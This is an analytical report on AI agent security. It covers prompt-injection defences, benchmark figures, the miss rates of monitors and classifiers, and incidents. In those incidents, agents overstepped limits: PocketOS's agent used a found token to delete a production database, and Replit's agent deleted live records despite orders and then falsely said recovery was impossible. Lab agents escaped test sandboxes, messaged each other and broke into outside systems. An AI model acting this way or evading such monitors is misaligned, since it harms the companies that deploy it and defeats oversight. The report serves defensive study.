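Researchers who test defences usually report both the attack success rate (the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal) and utility (the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes). They include utility because a vendor's figure for blocked attacks means little if the product also blocks half of the agent's legitimate work.

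Many of these numbers come from the AgentDojo benchmark, which has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. The agent works with a simulated bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service, or an office with email and a calendar, and the attack arrives in text that one of its tools returns. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes its original attacks as relatively simple, and in July 2026 Anthropic wrote that its models had saturated most public benchmarks. AgentDojo is still useful for comparing defences on the same older model.

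### Rules that hold when the model is fooled

Suppose Tom, the salesman with the email agent, asks it to find a client's address in her last message and send her a contract. In CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, one model sees only Tom's request and writes a short Python program that finds the message, extracts the address and sends the contract. A second model reads the message and returns the address. If the message also contains a hidden instruction to forward Tom's inbox, the second model can't do so because it has no tools, and the program has no step for forwarding the inbox.

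The attacker could still trick the second model into returning the wrong address. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026), and checks security policies before every tool call. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), this stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks.

CaMeL solves 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to teams of agents, predicts that this gap will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

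CaMeL requires a company to rebuild its agent around it, whereas *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sits between an existing agent and its tools. A language model reads the user's task, writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and proposes changes to them as the agent learns more. For example, once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, a new rule might allow messages only to that name. An SMT solver, a program that can prove whether one set of rules permits anything that another doesn't, checks each proposed change. Progent automatically applies changes that only remove permissions and requires approval for changes that add them.

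With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Singh and Srinivasa report that utility on AgentDojo fell slightly when there was no attack, from 79.4% to 76.3%. Under attack, utility rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, presumably because a blocked attack no longer diverts the agent from its task.

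Shi and colleagues got these results while automatically approving every added permission, a worst case meant to represent a user who pays no attention. The solver's check therefore had no effect on the main result. The protection came from mostly sensible rules written by a language model and a fixed procedure that enforced them. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every addition, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes added permissions, so a careful reviewer would not have much to read.

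Rules about tool calls can't stop an attack that doesn't need a tool call. In a travel test described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the attacker wins if the agent recommends the attacker's business in its final reply. This requires no tool call, so the policy engine has nothing to check. A few other attacks succeeded because the policy tracked where data came from but had no rule about a hotel's price or rating.

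### Gateways and sandboxes in 2026

More recent experiments test the kinds of control that platform teams install. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), an unprotected MCP-style system permitted 18 attacks. Access rules at the gateway and the services behind it prevented all 18, and the agent still completed 25 legitimate tasks. Under a blanket refusal policy, the agent completed only 14 of these tasks, and three attacks still succeeded. The access rules enforced the same conditions that the benchmark tests, so their perfect score shows that a gateway can enforce the right rules, but not that a busy platform team would write them.

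Singh and Srinivasa tested a harder case, in which the attack and the legitimate work use the same channel. A coding agent has to upload a status report to an approved service, and a hidden instruction tells it to send a file of secrets to that service too. They ran a small set of tasks 110 times and a larger set 300 times, using one open-weight model under five combinations of controls. They measured harm by what the receiving server got, rather than by which calls the controls had logged as blocked.

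A sandbox without network access prevented all the harm tested for, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 legitimate runs in the small set and 12 of 24 in the large one. Every failed run needed an upload. Adding a program outside the sandbox to send approved requests on the agent's behalf restored the uploads, but the program also sent out the secrets because it checked only each request's destination.

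Their next control refused any request containing a complete line from the secrets file. All the legitimate runs succeeded, but two attacks in the larger set got through by sending the secret value without the rest of its line. A stricter check that allowed only an exact text blocked the attack but also rejected legitimate reports with slightly different formatting. Ignoring formatting differences fixed this, though the follow-up had only four runs.

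These experiments are tiny, and the exact rates won't carry over to other agents, though the mechanism probably will. Singh and Srinivasa summarise it as "destination authorization is not payload authorization", meaning that a company that has approved a destination still has to decide what its agents may send there.

*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of real gateways. It tested seven MCP gateways, including Amazon's AgentCore, on 450 tasks in customer management, finance and travel. Four of the gateways show the agent every available tool, and the other three make the agent search for the tools it needs. The table gives the average for each type, counting only indirect attacks, which reach the agent through its tools or data rather than through the user's request.

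| Model and agent software | Gateway type | Legitimate tasks completed | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | Full list | 75.3% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | Search | 47.5% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | Full list | 87.2% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | Search | 85.1% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | Full list | 86.7% | 42.5% |
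| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | Search | 71.8% | 15.6% |

In the first pair of rows, the search gateways look much safer partly because the agent was performing badly overall. With one of them, it completed only 23.3% of its legitimate tasks, so it was also unlikely to complete the attacker's. GPT-5.4 gives a fairer comparison because it performs about equally well with both types of gateway. With that model, the search gateways cut successful attacks by about a third.

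Almost all of that gain came from attacks that planted malicious text in a tool. An agent that searches for tools is less likely to come across a malicious one. Hidden instructions in ordinary data succeeded about equally often with both types of agent, so a search gateway wouldn't protect Tom's agent from a malicious calendar invite.

With AgentCore and GPT-5.4, 48.7% of the indirect attacks succeeded. Zheng and colleagues ran the gateways in their default configurations and studied how they present tools. The result suggests that a company that sends its traffic through a gateway but writes no rules is still badly exposed. It isn't evidence against the Cedar policies that Amazon sells.

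Upgrading the model to GPT-5.4 reduced attacks through the full-list gateways, but attacks through the search gateways rose from 19.6% to 30.9%. GPT-5.4 is better at using a search gateway, which probably helps it with the attacker's task as well as the user's.

### What training achieves by itself

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on how well its models resist prompt injection. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan collected 1,804 attacks from public competitions, covering 37 scenarios in which a hijacked agent would leak or destroy data or spend money. Gray Swan estimated the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts.

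Against Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, which used an earlier version of the benchmark, Anthropic reported a 20.0% success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

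These models would expose a company to very different levels of risk, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Gray Swan tested Claude without its defences against prompt injection, but with the classifiers that block dangerous requests about hacking or biology. Anthropic understands that the other models ran on their public services, which may include additional safeguards. The rates also depend heavily on the attacks. Opus 5's rate for fifteen attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September, when the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

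Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker is persistent and learns from its attempts. Gray Swan, which also makes an automated attacker of this kind called Shade, trained a new version on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and 19.47% against Claude Sonnet 5, though it still broke Sonnet 5 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test harsher than real conditions, since real attackers don't know exactly which system they face and risk detection each time they try. That is fair, but companies still shouldn't assume that a well-trained model is immune to attack.

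OpenAI discloses less than Anthropic. According to VentureBeat, its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covers prompt injection in one section, which gives a score for robustness to known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. A bank comparing the two companies therefore has to rely largely on figures that Anthropic chose to publish. Those figures also go out of date quickly, since Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

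### Whether the two layers add up

Besides GatewayBench, several experiments on prompt injection vary both the model and the runtime control. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded.

| Test and control | Model | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Progent's rules | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, Progent's rules | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
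| AgentDojo, Progent's rules | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| Browser attacks, auto mode | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Browser attacks, auto mode | Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| New Shade attacker, injection probes | Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| New Shade attacker, injection probes | Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% |

In Shi and colleagues' test, combining fixed rules with a resistant model worked better than using either alone, but most of the improvement for GPT-4o came from the rules. The rules reduced the gap between the best and worst models from 35 percentage points to less than one, making the model's own resistance almost unnecessary on this benchmark.

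Auto mode, the monitoring feature in Anthropic's products, had a similar effect in the July browser tests. The attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 environments. With auto mode on, one of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none succeeded against Opus 5. Both results are too close to zero to show whether the better model still helps when the monitor is on.

The new Shade attacker makes a difference easier to see. The control was a set of probes that scan text from tools for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. The probes stopped about 80% of the attacks that would have succeeded against Opus 5, but only 19% of those that would have succeeded against Sonnet 5. If the probes had been equally effective for both models, the attack success rate against Sonnet 5 would have fallen to about 4%, not 15.76%. The attacks that succeed against a more resistant model may also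 be the ones the probes tend to miss. If so, a company can't multiply the failure rates of its two layers to get the combined risk.

One layer can weaken the other. In the new Shade test, a safeguard against misuse by the user made the Fable 5.1 agent easier for an outsider to hijack. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possible hacking, the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of requests in the test. Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

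Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 browser scenarios ten times each in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with each product's monitor on and off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without a monitor and 5.83% with one. For three recent Claude models, the rates were 0.09% and zero. The Claude models without a monitor resisted attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol with one, which is a good reason to care about training. The results with monitors are harder to interpret because each company used its own, and OpenAI released a new version of its monitor before Anthropic published the results.

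All these experiments vary how easily an outsider can fool a benign agent. None keeps the controls fixed and swaps in a model with harmful goals of its own, a case Singh and Srinivasa explicitly exclude. The evidence on whether the effects of runtime controls and model-level defences add up is therefore limited to prompt injection.

### Approval prompts and monitors in coding agents

Coding agents traditionally ask the user before they run a command. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users approve 93% of these requests, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands.

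Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one command awaiting approval with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own code, so they may have cared less than an engineer whose production database was at risk. Still, engineers would have to be far more careful than the testers to match auto mode.

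Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

Auto mode combines the injection probes with a classifier that judges actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. Harmless actions such as reading a file skip the classifier, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can undo. The classifier gives every other action a quick yes-or-no check and reasons at length only about those it flags.

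The second stage makes the monitor bearable to use, but it also lets more harmful actions through. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

| Set of actions | Error measured | Quick check only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

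The 17% miss rate corresponds to the 83% catch rate given earlier. It is based on only 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history.

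*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* on besthub.dev reports that outside testers found much worse results with their own scenarios, which varied how many objects an action would affect and how risky the environment was. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Some of the misses were actions that never reach the classifier, such as edits to project files, but auto mode still missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions that do reach it.

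The two miss rates are compatible because Anthropic used actions from real sessions, while the outside testers designed scenarios to probe the limits of permission. The test also used an older model, Sonnet 4.6. But a company whose engineers often give vague instructions should probably expect a miss rate above 17%.

After Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked the classifier for two weeks, Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository is public, to make it harder to fool. Across Apollo's attacks, including some that Anthropic never saw, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. However, attackers have defeated many published filters by adapting their attacks to the particular filter.

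A cheaper monitor may not help. In an experiment from *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a small model judged another small model's tool calls on AgentDojo. One judge reduced successful attacks but also cut completed tasks from 25.4% to 18.0%. A second, larger judge had no detectable effect on attacks.

Sandboxing doesn't depend on judging anyone's intentions, but it needs more upkeep. Anthropic describes its own sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. The same trade-off stopped the uploads in Singh and Srinivasa's experiment. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions. The experiment with testers suggests that this works only if review requests are rare enough for people to read them.

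### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. In a hypothetical example, a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, 10 of which are harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day it would catch 9 harmful calls and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
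|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful calls | 9 | 1 |
| 99,990 harmless calls | About 1,000 | About 98,990 |

The share of alarms that are real is:

(10 × 0.9) / (10 × 0.9 + 99,990 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9%

A person who checks every alarm will find about 111 harmless calls for each harmful one. Most people would soon start to assume that the next alarm is false.

Even if the monitor caught 99% of harmful calls instead of 90%, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms helps more. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the company would get about 400 false alarms a day, and 2.2% of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless call in 11,000.

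In auto mode, a false alarm usually leads to only one extra attempt, because the system blocks the action and tells the agent to find a safer way. It involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a steady false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent making only harmless calls would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 calls.

The monitor in the example also misses one harmful call a day, or 365 a year. A company could accept that if the missed calls deleted scratch files, but if one could delete the customer database, the company should remove the agent's permission to delete it.

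## Incidents at organisations that deploy agents

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. As far as its founder, Jer Crane, knew, the agent had no permission to do so. Crane published a long account while the data was still missing, and Railway, which hosted the database, published its own after recovering the data. The two accounts agree on what the agent did but not on which safeguards were available.

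### The PocketOS deletion

The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On Friday 24 April, it was doing a routine task in staging when it found a credential that didn't match. Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume at Railway. It searched for the token it needed and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent then sent Railway a single request, which deleted the production database, and apparently its backups, in nine seconds.

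On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told the news site Decrypt that Railway recovered the data 30 minutes after he contacted Crane, according to *AI Agent Deletes Startup’s Database In 9 Seconds, Founder Says*, a repost by globalcommunityweekly. A support engineer had assumed that colleagues were already handling the case, and the ticket lapsed for more than 24 hours. This delay therefore caused much of the disruption to the rental firms that weekend.

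Crane's version spread before news of the recovery did. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records "significant data loss". But Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the customer has all its data back.

### What could have stopped it

The token had far more access than its job required. Crane complains that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, and that customers could limit a project token to a single environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token, and that the easiest route gave people more access than they needed.

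A narrower token of this kind might not have saved the database. Crane needed the token to manage domains, presumably for the live service, so it would have had to work in production. The limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works but not what it can do there. Crane also asks for tokens limited by operation. A token that could only change domains could not have deleted a volume. PocketOS could also have kept the token out of any file the agent could read.

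PocketOS's separation between staging and production failed for a related reason. The same token worked in both environments. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. If the agent had only had access to a staging credential, PocketOS would have lost only some test data.

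Somebody who deletes a volume in Railway's dashboard has 48 hours to undo it, but Railway's programming interface deleted the volume immediately. Crane objects that the interface didn't ask for confirmation. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, in a thread mirrored by hackernews4u, asked where in a programming interface anyone would type "DELETE" to confirm. It's a fair question, and an agent that can send the request can usually send the confirmation too. Crane avoids this problem by demanding approval through a separate channel, such as a text message, that the agent can't complete.

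Railway chose a delay instead, and now holds every deletion made through the interface for 48 hours. This seems better than a confirmation for this kind of mistake because nobody has to judge the request in advance, although somebody still has to notice the deletion in time. Crane noticed within minutes, but a company that loses a rarely used archive on a Friday evening could easily miss it until Monday.

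The two companies also disagree about the backups. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and Crane argues that copies stored in the same place as the original hardly count as backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway keeps separate disaster copies offsite for all its customers. Railway has since started delaying the deletion of backups too. But a copy that customers can't find or restore themselves is of limited use during a weekend outage. A nightly copy with another provider, under a credential the agent couldn't access, would have limited PocketOS's loss to about a day of bookings.

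The remaining factor is the model's own choice. Cursor's instructions told the agent never to run destructive commands in git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, so the rule didn't literally cover it, though any engineer would have understood its intent. Crane calls the agent's explanation a confession and treats it as evidence. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* more sensibly advises caution about details that come from the chatbot, since a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

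It is undisputed that the agent used a credential it had not been given for the task, then did something irreversible that nobody had asked for. A model more likely to stop and ask could have done so when the credential didn't match, or again before it sent the request.

Crane emphasises that PocketOS was using the most capable model it could buy, to pre-empt the objection that it should have used a better one. But a more capable model is not necessarily more restrained, and similar reports have continued with newer models. In *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, Gil (2026) mentions two people who said in July 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their data, in one case a whole production database.

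Crane's demands concern confirmations, tokens, backups, recovery times, and vendors that rely on system prompts for safety. Crane doesn't ask Anthropic to train a more cautious model, and leaves the question of the model's responsibility for a later article. Railway's fixes are all to its infrastructure. Abdelwahab's claim that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" with Railway's MCP server, which has a fixed set of tools, is too strong. PocketOS's agent did its damage by calling the ordinary interface with a token it found, and an agent connected to the MCP server could do the same if it found another token.

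### Four cases with other causes

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, which sells a tool that builds software from plain-English descriptions, deleted a live database belonging to the business community SaaStr. Replit gave the agent access to live data by default, and the app used one database for both testing and real customers. The agent deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, despite eleven warnings in capital letters not to change anything.

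The agent also claimed that recovery was impossible. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, then found that the rollback worked, as his posts in LatestLY show. Anyone who believed the agent might have given up on data that was still there.

Hardly anyone disputes this case. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post that NDTV reproduces, and announced separate databases for development and production. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and can read only a copy of it. It can still change the structure of the development database, and Replit applies those changes to production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so the final check depends on a customer who may have no database experience. Some copied apps kept the old design, sharing a database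 with the original app until Replit shut those databases down in June 2026.

In the same month, an attacker used a GitHub token with excessive permissions to put malicious code into the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q, a coding assistant. The release process then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) describes commands meant to delete users' files and cloud resources. The code was supposed to pass these commands to Amazon's command-line agent, but a syntax error made the call fail.

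Because of a typing mistake by the attacker, the agent never received the instructions to wipe customers' computers. A well-trained model might have refused those instructions, but the incident did not test this. AWS's first notice described an attempted change that affected no end users. AWS later replaced that notice with an update admitting that it had distributed the code to customers, though it maintains that the code changed nothing on their systems.

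In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud went down for 13 hours. According to GeekWire, four people told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames "user error" rather than AI, specifically a role with the wrong permissions. It says the outage affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the outage.

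These explanations are compatible. Amazon told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. That explains how the deletion was possible, but not the decision to delete. The Decoder quotes Amazon calling the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence", so Amazon accepts that they were involved. Amazon sells Kiro and has a reason to prefer the explanation about permissions, while the newspaper's sources are anonymous. The newspaper also reported a second outage, which Amazon says took place outside its cloud business.

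The last case may not involve an agent. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent into its server, and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) puts the loss at many hundreds of days' work. According to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed human error at Mastiff and a failed backup, and found that no AI was involved. The raw footage survived, and the series will start in 2027 instead of November.

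TV4 conducted the only reported investigation, so its version deserves more weight, but the original story came out first. In *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, Prada (2026) gives TV4's explanation under the headline but then says that an agent deleted the show. In either version, a working backup would have saved the edit.

| Case | What the agent did | Missing infrastructure control | Would a better-disposed model have stopped? | What changed afterwards |
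|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deleted a production volume with a token it found | Token limited by operation, delayed deletion, backups the customer could restore | Probably, since nobody asked for the deletion | Railway delays deletions and offers an undo |
| Replit | Deleted live records despite orders to change nothing | Separate production database | Very probably | Agent can't modify production data |
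| Amazon Q | Nothing, because the attacker's code failed | Narrower build token, check before release | Possibly, but the instructions never reached it | AWS replaced the credentials and the extension |
| Kiro | Deleted an environment, according to anonymous sources | Narrower role, second person's approval | Unclear, since engineers had let it make changes | Amazon requires peer review for production access |
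| Television edit | Deleted the edit, according to anonymous sources; nothing, according to TV4 | Working backup | Only if an agent was involved | The producers are recutting the series |

The fourth column is a judgement, because nobody has rerun these events with a different model.

### Cyera's 188 cases

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by Cyera, which sells data security software, draws on 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. Its sources include the AI Incident Database, the OECD's trackers, the security press and developers' discussion threads. Halamish and Tokarev used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, select relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to companies. In 188 of them, an AI system caused harm in production without an attacker.

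The largest group is real-world damage, with 137 cases. Of those, 65 involved deleted data or code, 30 disrupted services, 23 caused hidden corruption such as invented records, and 19 lost money. Another 59 cases involved poor access control or agents that got around their limits, and 22 exposed data or secrets. Halamish and Tokarev found that in almost all the deletions, a coding agent with access to a command line or repository ran destructive commands without a confirmation step. That is probably their most useful finding, and it matches PocketOS.

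The exact numbers are less reliable. The three main groups add up to 218, not 188. Some cases may belong to two groups, but the report doesn't explain the overlap. Its chart shows 69 deletions and 10 financial losses, while the text gives 65 and 19. Halamish and Tokarev also describe three separate incidents in which agents stuck in loops ran up bills of $47,000 each. The matching amounts could be a coincidence, or the incidents could be one story retold with different details.

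Some of the cases only loosely fit the description of an agent causing damage. In one, a customer service system at Sears exposed 3.7 million records through a publicly accessible database, which sounds like an ordinary storage mistake. Others come from a single user's complaint on GitHub. The collection includes the Kiro outage without mentioning Amazon's denial, and its longer version reports that PocketOS permanently lost some data, which contradicts Railway's account. "Verified" seems to mean that a reviewer judged the report relevant and credible, not that anyone examined the logs.

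Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. They attribute the rise to companies letting agents act unattended. That is plausible, but the number of incidents also depends on how many agents are in use. If the 27 cases are part of the 188 and all the others happened in the six months from December 2025, the monthly count rose from about 2.5 to about 27, roughly elevenfold. If companies were running twenty times as many agents by then, each agent had become less likely to cause a reported incident. More press attention would also raise the count without any change in how agents behave.

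Cyera has a commercial interest in the report's conclusions. Its researchers recommend approval for irreversible actions, permissions no broader than the user's, spending limits, logs, and controls that act while the agent is working, including the kinds of data protection product that Cyera sells. Most of this is good advice, and some of it would have helped PocketOS. But the researchers didn't test these controls on any of the 344 cases, so their claim that the controls would have prevented most of them is an opinion.

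Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their collection favours public and dramatic incidents and so probably undercounts exposed secrets and excessive permissions, which companies can fix quietly or never notice.

### What case reports leave out

A collection of incidents can't show how often agents fail, because it doesn't include the total number of agents in use. Sixty-five deletions would be alarming among a thousand agents but very few among ten million, and nobody has published the number of agents with permission to delete production data. The same problem prevents comparisons between products, since a popular coding agent will appear in more reports than an obscure one even if it is safer.

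Near misses are mostly absent too. If PocketOS's token had been able to change only domains, Railway would have returned an error, the agent would have tried something else, and Crane would have had no incident to report. Amazon Q is a rare exception, and it became public because the malicious code had already reached customers. Cases in which a model noticed the danger and asked for help are also rarely reported, because a question in a chat window isn't newsworthy.

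Readers can't use the table to choose between better infrastructure and better models. An agent can delete a database only if nothing stops it, so every successful deletion involves a missing control, no matter how good most companies' controls are. Nearly every deletion also involves a bad choice by a model, even if models rarely make such choices. The cases have still led Railway and Replit to make specific repairs.

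Companies could collect some of the missing evidence. A gateway such as Amazon's already records the calls it refuses, so a platform team could count how often its agents attempt a forbidden deletion and check which attempts would have done harm. The team would also have to read transcripts to count the times a model held back without being blocked. If several companies published both counts along with the number of tasks their agents ran, outsiders could start to estimate how often each happens.

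## Incidents at the AI laboratories

In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems during testing, and both laboratories published long reviews of both the models and the infrastructure. A laboratory can examine the model after its own incident because it trained it. It can replay a run from any point, change one piece of evidence and see whether the model acts differently. It also runs the infrastructure, or pays a partner to, so it can find out which control was missing. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway could repair its own interface but couldn't examine the model that had called it.

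The agents were taking cybersecurity tests, which laboratories use to measure how well a model can hack. Many of these are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The laboratories had switched off safeguards that customers' models have, because they would interfere with the test. Since the agents were told to attack something and had fewer controls than a customer's agent, these incidents are not a sound basis for estimating how often an ordinary coding agent misbehaves.

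### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts machine learning models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out most of this activity.

The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. They found previously unknown flaws in a service that OpenAI had provided in the test environment, and used the service to reach the internet and leave each other messages. Agents with separate tasks began sharing their findings. Some then searched outside services, including Hugging Face, for answers to the test.

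Many of the agents were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Many agents already had the right flag but kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read online that the grader also checked how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the continued attacks didn't improve their scores.

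The agents also influenced one another. One hesitated to run code on a real company's system, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board. This resembles prompt injection, except that the message came from a fellow agent instead of an attacker. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part.

In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant the agent's behavior was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

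OpenAI has monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, though OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from the investigation, and someone would still have had to understand the alert. OpenAI also built a test of how readily the model compromises infrastructure. Running the model with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt could reduce the rate of compromise more than a hundredfold.

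### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. It was able to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

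Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Public collections of incidents lack a total from which to calculate such a rate. However, this rate isn't useful because the total includes every run in which a connection was possible, and many of those agents may never have had one.

The review also missed a fourth incident, from January. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that its search had overlooked, and one of them contained the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, covers all four incidents and describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the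 same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic's confidence in that result therefore depends partly on one model's ability to recognise misbehaviour by others.

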